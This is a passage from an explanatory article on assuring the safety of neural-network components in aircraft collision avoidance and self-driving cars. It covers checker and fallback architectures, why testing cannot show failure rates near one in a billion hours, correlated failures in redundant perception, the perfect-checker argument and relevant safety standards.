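Both hybrids would fit into current avionics, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the vertical one to about 20 mebibytes. A worse network increases the number of stored entries but does not make the system less accurate. Christensen and colleagues think the horizontal networks have trouble where an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, the same kind of jump that caused the warehouse robot's faulty turn.

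Christensen and colleagues claim 100 per cent correct output, but only for the entries in the table. Real encounters fall between entries, where the original system interpolates between neighbouring values and the hybrid uses the nearest entry. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. The hybrid may then treat an aircraft 10,000 feet away as if it were almost 800 feet to one side of its real position. Near a boundary between two instructions, this error could change which one the hybrid gives. Damour and colleagues' proofs cover the space between entries, although for a narrower set of encounters.

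The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. At a similar spacing, each part of the full horizontal table would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified version. An output counts as correct if it agrees with the table, so a mistake in the model behind the table would affect both the network and its fallback.

### Main system, checker and fallback in self-driving cars

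Designs for self-driving cars contain a main system, a checker and a fallback, under various names. The Autonomous, an industry working group, has analysed such designs. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calls its arrangement Primary–Guardian–Fallback. The car follows the Primary if the Guardian accepts its output and the Fallback otherwise.

The Guardian only checks whether the Primary's path is safe, so, unlike a voter, it works even when there are several right answers. The table shows what the car does in each case.

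| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Car follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right or wrong | A right output |
| Right | Rejects by mistake | Right | A right output |
| Right | Rejects by mistake | Wrong | A wrong output |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | A right output |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | A wrong output |
| Wrong | Accepts by mistake | Right or wrong | A wrong output |

The car follows a wrong output only when two of the three parts make a mistake at once. The formula for a majority vote among three versions therefore applies if the parts fail independently. As with majority voting, a shared weakness, such as a camera that all three parts rely on, makes the formula unreliable.

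A company's statement that its car has a separate checker therefore describes the car's structure, but does not establish how often the parts fail together or what share of dangerous situations the checker prevents. Both figures can change with each software release. Terrosi and colleagues cite Waymo and NVIDIA material on collecting data from vehicle fleets and training the driving software further. Their simulation and the golf cart tests are independent evidence that checkers have weaknesses, but neither involved a commercial vehicle.

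The checker can also intervene less drastically by blocking individual unacceptable actions, which is called shielding. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that controllers that use large, general-purpose models to interpret unusual scenes should not have unrestricted authority over safety-critical behaviour, and it combines shielding with switching. If the controller tries to overtake when the oncoming lane is not clear, a shield can block the overtaking and let the car continue behind the vehicle ahead, without an emergency stop.

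A car's fallback is harder to keep simple than a warehouse robot's. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision from behind, so the fallback should take the car to the hard shoulder. If a lane change takes 5 seconds and a car behind is travelling 10 metres per second faster, that car gains 50 metres during the manoeuvre. The fallback must therefore detect traffic well over 50 metres behind and judge its speed. This makes the fallback depend on perception too, perhaps on another neural network, so engineers cannot verify it as thoroughly as a program that only brakes.

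## How much safety can be claimed

When engineers cannot verify a program completely, they can run it for a long time and count its failures. This may be enough for a warehouse robot that can stop. For a system whose failure could kill many people, the testing would take far too long to be practical.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how this leads to a maximum failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic failures, each of those 100 failures may occur at most about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

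Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be so long that a program with exactly this failure rate would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours.

The required running time is about 340,000 years, or 3 billion hours. A thousand copies running continuously would still need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the total to 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, every change to the program restarts the count.

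Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system before it first failed. If the system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

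Experience in service adds more hours, but not enough to show that the limit is met. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours by the time of the report on Qantas flight 72. Even with no failures, that many hours would support a claim no stronger than about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is 100 times the limit.

Engineers might also extrapolate from how quickly a program improves during debugging. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, five repairs reduced one program's probability of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after about 17 repairs, if it processed only one input a minute. Finding the last fault would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed. A flight computer processes far more inputs per hour, which raises the time to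 tens of thousands of years or more.

### What the assumption of independence hides

If three versions of a program fail independently, voting among them could support a safety claim that would be impractical to establish by testing the whole system. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. With independent failures, at least two versions fail together with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers can test a version to one failure in a million in about five weeks, whereas testing the whole system to 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 34,000 years.

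The assumption that the versions fail independently has taken the place of testing the whole system. Without that assumption, according to Butler and Finelli, the probability that this system fails within an hour could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 100. Knowing each version's failure rate does not narrow this range. Engineers would have to measure how often each pair of versions fails together. Because any pair failing together can defeat the vote, each pair's rate must be below the limit for the whole system, and measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the system itself.

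A long test without coincident failures can also mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no coincident failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

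Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither: set requirements low enough to test, or give up on establishing reliability by experiment. Diverse software may still work better than engineers can demonstrate. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus's flight controls had accumulated massive experience, apparently without a critical failure in the parts with diverse software.

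Assessors can accept a shorter test if they have other reasons to trust a program. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with evidence from development and verification. This method makes the least favourable assumptions that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that a program has no faults, but has no opinion on how often it would fail if it had some, then after *T* hours without a failure the expected failure rate is at most about 0.04/*T* per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes 40 million hours instead of 3 billion, although 10⁻⁹ is now an average and not an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence. Forty million hours is still about 4,500 years, and the reduction is valid only if the initial 90 per cent was justified.

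*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites extensions of this method for software that keeps changing. In one, safe driving before an update also counts towards the safety claim made after it, assuming the update was an improvement. This assumption needs its own evidence, because in simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, a car with a checker crashed more often when its controller was better.

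### How much driving redundancy can save

For self-driving cars, the usual standard is a human driver. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) starts from the 2019 German rate of about one traffic death per 250 million kilometres. In its most favourable case, society expects an automated car to be ten times safer and accepts that perception errors cause half of the remaining deaths. The limit is then one fatal perception error in 5 billion kilometres, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets it takes 15 billion kilometres without such an error. With one labelled image every 10 metres, labelling alone would cost more than a trillion euros.

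Redundancy could greatly reduce the testing needed, provided that the subsystems fail independently. Suppose the car has two such perception subsystems and overlooks a pedestrian only if both do. Each may then fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, because the square of that per-kilometre probability equals the limit for the whole system. Testing both subsystems separately would take about 520,000 kilometres, whereas testing the whole system would take nearly 29,000 times that distance.

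If both subsystems fail with probability *p* per kilometre and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is much larger than the first unless ρ is about as small as *p*, which here is 0.000014. The table applies the formula to the same limit, with separate test drives for each subsystem.

| Correlation between failures | Each subsystem may fail once in | Test driving for both |
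|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 km | 0.5 million km |
| 0.0001 | 510,000 km | 3.8 million km |
| 0.01 | 50 million km | 370 million km |
| 0.25 | 1.25 billion km | 9.2 billion km |
| 0.6 | 3 billion km | 22 billion km |

With a correlation of 0.6, testing the subsystems takes longer than the 15 billion kilometres for the whole car.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between pairs of small networks that recognised letters or everyday objects. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images, and from 0.57 to 0.66 for networks trained on separate halves. Using a different architecture or different initial weights made almost no difference. When networks saw handwritten digits from different angles, as a simple substitute for different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. Penalising pairs for shared errors during training brought the correlation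 on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

These networks were simple even for 2021, so the figures do little to predict how a modern car's detectors would fail. The language models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and the object detectors that Nagao and Machida tested are more recent, but their errors were also far from independent.

Even if a developer's subsystems were independent, proving it would be difficult, because the uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

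*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) still lists redundancy as a way to reduce testing, provided that developers either verify independence or include the dependence in their statistics. Its beta-binomial model can represent an error probability that varies between situations, much like the difficulty function. For two sensors, this model leads to the formula above. For faults such as wrong calibration, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends dedicated fault detection in addition to redundancy.

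Simulation can supply additional kilometres, but the safety claim then also depends on the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues had to restrict their golf cart's simulated laser scanner to a 30-degree sector ahead because the software was too slow. The simulator simulated only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing varied so much that the researchers could not repeat a test exactly.

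### A checker that may be perfect

In one special case, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

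A system as simple as the secondary one might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let *p* be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and *i* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
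2. A perfect channel never fails, so the simple channel must be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main channel does.
4. Perfection is a permanent property of the simple channel, so for known values of *p* and *i*, a failure of the main channel on one demand does not change the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

Therefore,

P(system fails) ≤ *p* × *i*.

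Hard inputs make it invalid to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs. They do not matter here because the third step already assumes that the simple channel, if imperfect, fails on all of the main channel's hard inputs.

Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁴ and *i* is 10⁻². Engineers can support this value of *p* with about 30,000 failure-free test demands that represent real use. The value of *i* means that assessors are 99 per cent confident that the simple channel will never fail, for instance because they have a formal proof and have found no failures in testing. The system then fails on at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ of demands. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take 3 million failure-free demands. The 10⁻⁶ is an average over what the assessors consider possible. If they are right, 99 out of 100 such systems would never fail, and the remaining one would fail on up to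 one demand in 10,000.

Both channels might still follow the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such common causes, which gives *C* + *p* × *i*. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, the limit that UK guidance recommended for common-cause claims in civil nuclear systems. The total in the example rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and making the simple channel more reliable hardly reduces it. Littlewood and Rushby say this may mean either that people should distrust claims of extremely high reliability or that this way of handling common causes is too cautious for systems that need such reliability.

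The same reasoning applies to a checker that monitors an operating controller. If the controller violates a safety requirement once in 100,000 hours and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the checker misses dangerous failures at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Assessors must add to this rate the failures of anything the two share, such as sensors. They also need a separate claim about false alarms, because only the checker causes these. If a false alarm is dangerous, the probability that the checker can raise one may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶.

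A checker that works perfectly may still do harm if engineers give it the wrong property to check. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data connections. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor met its requirements, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty connection.

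In February 2005, two engines on an A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored the unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

### Why a learned checker rarely qualifies

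The product *p* × *i* gives a better bound than *p* alone only if there is a real chance that the checker never fails. If the checker is a neural network that missed even one pedestrian in testing, it is certainly imperfect, so *i* is 1 and the bound is just *p*. Retraining might correct that error, but the new network may have new faults. Passing every test does little to show that a network is perfect, because strong evidence of perfection requires a proof against a precise specification, which learned components usually lack.

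Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise apply the product rule only to channels simple enough that they might be perfect. They also consider "quasi-perfect" channels, which almost never fail, but showing by testing alone that a learned checker is quasi-perfect would again take impossibly long. Such a checker can still prevent accidents, but its developers have to measure how often it fails together with the main system.

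*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests that subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing a car to a safe stop, might avoid machine learning and so allow conventional verification. However, if such a subsystem relies on a neural network's list of obstacles, a claim that the subsystem is perfect does not cover the list. The list is wrong in some situations, so developers need to measure its reliability.

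### What standards give credit for

Safety standards allow some credit for diverse software, but much less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would give. DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for airborne software, grades software by how serious its failure would be, from level E up to level A. Meeting level A does not entitle a developer to claim a particular failure rate. Engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar versions are, so dissimilarity normally counts as additional protection after each version has met its verification objectives.

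Littlewood and Rushby cite ARP4754, a guideline for complete aircraft systems that gives more credit to a checker. In its example, a main channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A together form a level A system. They also cite a group of certification experts from the Americas and Europe that was concerned that no development process can give enough confidence in a single complex program, and so recommended diverse implementations or simple designs.

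Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, two elements with the same capability against design faults can together count as one level higher if they are sufficiently independent. Developers can't repeat the step to gain further levels. One level corresponds to a factor of ten in the target failure rate. This is at the lower end of the average gain of one or two orders of magnitude that Bloomfield and colleagues infer from experiments with diverse programs.

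ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D. Its 2018 edition allows developers to divide a level D requirement between two elements, for example at level B each or at levels C and A. They have to show that the elements are sufficiently independent, and the targets for random hardware failures stay the same. Work on a new edition had begun by the mid-2020s, so developers need to check which edition applies.

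Newer documents address learned components directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses supervision by conventional components, redundancy and diversity, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and calls for a reasoned argument that the AI in a vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, similarly requires a safety case for an autonomous vehicle without prescribing an architecture. Under ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600, a developer can use a second network as evidence but has to justify any claim that it is independent.

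The aviation standard DO-178C calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, which they cannot do in the usual way for a neural network's weights. EASA published a second version of its provisional guidance on machine learning in 2024. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for learned components in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324.
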